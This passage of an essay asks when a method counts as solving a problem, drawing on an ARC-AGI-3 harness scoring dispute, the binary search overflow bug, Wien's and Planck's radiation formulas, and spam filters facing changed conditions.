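François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, uses a sensible rule for such cases. He rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to all of a company's API customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him on an earlier dispute. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI then ran it with settings that kept the reasoning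 and summarised older material, and reported 38.3 per cent. Those settings could help with any long task, not just these games. Chollet accepted that companies might use different settings if they clearly reported them and the cost.

If the Provider Adapter meets Chollet's rule, 99.9 per cent fairly describes what OpenAI's customers can get from Astra on these games. The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing Astra with another company's model under the same conditions. Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the same two scores on 28 October.

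Astra with the Provider Adapter has nearly solved the well-defined problem of finishing these games efficiently, but neither score shows whether Astra can learn to act in any unfamiliar environment. ARC Prize says that a near-perfect score is not proof of artificial general intelligence, partly because the test uses closed environments. Nobody has specified all the environments that "any unfamiliar environment" includes, so the larger question remains open in much the way Marcus suggests.

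### Conditions on proved methods

Methods with a proof also depend on conditions outside the problem statement. Running Euclid's algorithm on a computer requires working hardware and two positive whole numbers that fit in its memory, but the problem of finding a greatest common divisor doesn't mention hardware or memory. If a method that depends on such conditions doesn't solve the problem, then no computer has ever solved a problem, and learned methods are no worse than other methods.

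A defender of the argument can reply, largely correctly, that the conditions on Euclid's algorithm are known and easy to check. A programmer can add a line of code that rejects any input that isn't a positive whole number. The check takes almost no time and doesn't require knowing the answer. The owner of a spam filter has no such simple way to check whether people still want the same mail.

But programmers also overlook conditions. Binary search is a standard way to find an entry in a sorted list. It checks the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats. Jon Bentley gave a proof of a binary search program in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*. Twenty years later, Joshua Bloch reported that this program and the one he had written for Java's standard library contained the same bug. To find the middle of the list, both programs added two positions and halved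 the sum. In a list of more than about a billion entries, the sum could exceed the largest whole number the program could store. The bug had been in Java for about nine years. Bentley's proof assumed that whole numbers could be any size, and neither program checked that the sum was small enough to store.

A stronger reply distinguishes errors in a method from errors in its execution. When a sum is too large to store or a chip is faulty, the computer has not carried out the procedure that was proved correct. But a network that labels two separate cliques as connected may have performed every calculation correctly. The error is then in its method, which gives the wrong answer on an instance that the problem covers, and better hardware would not fix it.

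This reply successfully defends the premise for networks that use such shortcuts, but it doesn't show that learning is to blame. The leap-year clock will also carry out its rule perfectly in 2100 and show the wrong date. Its programmer could fix this by making it reject dates after 2099, and the maker of a learned system can sometimes add a similar check. Whether programmed or learned, a system is sound if it rejects every case outside a range where someone has shown it to be right. Such checks are often hard to find for networks. For example, to check that a graph has no connected points more than nine steps apart, one must already know which points are connected.

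### When the conditions change

Perhaps a spam filter from 2010 did solve its problem, and the mail of 2018 was a new problem. On this view, the problem changes when the conditions change, so a condition that no longer holds never counts against the original solution.

The philosopher Thomas Nickles gives some support to this idea. In *Scientific Problems and Constraints* (1978), he asked how far a scientific problem can be identified with the constraints on its solution. He developed the answer in *Scientific Problems* (1980), and in 1981 he defined a problem as all the constraints on the solution plus the demand that someone find it. Under this definition, people can look for a solution they don't yet have because they can know what constraints it must satisfy. The definition also implies that problems with different constraints are different problems.

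Nickles was writing about science, but his definition also suits practical problems, and *Research Problems* (Elliott, 2019) argues that an account of research problems should cover those too. When someone changes jobs and no longer wants a trade newsletter, the constraint on where the filter should put it changes. It is reasonable to say that the filter had solved the old problem and now has a new one to solve.

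Other cases are less favourable to this view, because Nickles also held that a problem can have constraints that nobody has discovered yet. The historical case he used in 1978 is an example. In 1859 the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff argued that the radiation from a perfectly black body depends only on its temperature and the wavelength, and physicists then had to find the formula. Wilhelm Wien published one in 1896 that agreed well with the measurements then available. In 1900 new measurements at much longer wavelengths disagreed with it, and Max Planck found a formula that fitted both the old and the new measurements.

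Wien's formula gives a fraction

1 − e^(−*x*), with *x* = 0.0144 / λ*T*,

of the radiation in Planck's formula, where λ is the wavelength in metres and *T* the temperature in kelvins. For orange light from a body at 1,500 kelvins, with a wavelength of 0.6 millionths of a metre, the two formulas agree to better than one part in a million. At 50 millionths of a metre, Wien's formula gives only 17 per cent of Planck's value.

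In 1900 physicists were still working on the same problem, which was to find a formula for every wavelength. That problem had always included long waves, so the measurements showed that Wien's formula had never solved it, although for a few years nobody could tell.

Whether a change of conditions changes the problem depends on what the person wanted from a solution before the change. Image spam is more like the long waves than like the change of job. Someone who installed a spam filter in 2010 presumably wanted it to work on the next year's mail too. If so, the problem included messages with their text in an image, even though few people may have thought of them. A researcher who only wanted to reproduce the labels on an old collection had a narrower problem, which the filter may have solved.

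### Naming the problem afterwards

If people may choose the problem after seeing the results, every method solves something, because they can define the problem as the instances the method got right. The program that always answers 1 exactly solves the problem of finding the greatest common divisor of pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. Similarly, a spam filter perfectly sorts the messages it sorts correctly, and KataGo wins all the games of Go it wins. These claims are true but useless, because no result could have shown them to be false.

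A narrower problem is more informative if people can describe it without referring to the method's successes. "Which years from 1901 to 2099 are leap years?" meets this standard, and anyone can see whether a year is in the range. "Pairs of numbers with no common factor" meets it only formally, because the description doesn't mention the program but users would have to find the greatest common divisor themselves to know whether they could rely on the answer.

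Engineers reduce the risk by defining the problem first. The University of Western Australia's design notes, *Problem completion*, distinguish constraints, which a design either meets or fails, from criteria, which it can meet to varying degrees. Designers using the notes should record all the constraints and criteria before they judge any candidate design. They should find them by imagining the product at each stage of its life and everyone and everything that will interact with it. The University of Cambridge's *Problem statement* makes designers responsible for clearing up misunderstandings with the client and warns them against artificial constraints, which make the problem narrower than it is. If a spam filter fails and its maker then decides that the client only wanted protection from text spam, the maker has added an artificial constraint.

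Narrowing a problem afterwards can be reasonable, as long as everyone treats the result as a new claim. Physicists now use Newton's law where gravity is weak and speeds are low, a limit they recognised long after Newton. Similarly, the researchers who studied connected points restricted their claim about two-layer networks to distances of up to nine steps. Both narrower claims could have turned out wrong when tested on new cases.

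Without a proof, the narrower claim needs a test on cases that were not used to choose it. If the maker of a spam filter decides that it works on messages without images, and the filter then correctly sorts all of 30 new messages of that kind, drawn at random, that would be good evidence that its error rate on such messages is below 10 per cent. If the maker had originally claimed that the filter had solved the problem of spam in 2010, this result would be useful but would not make that claim true.
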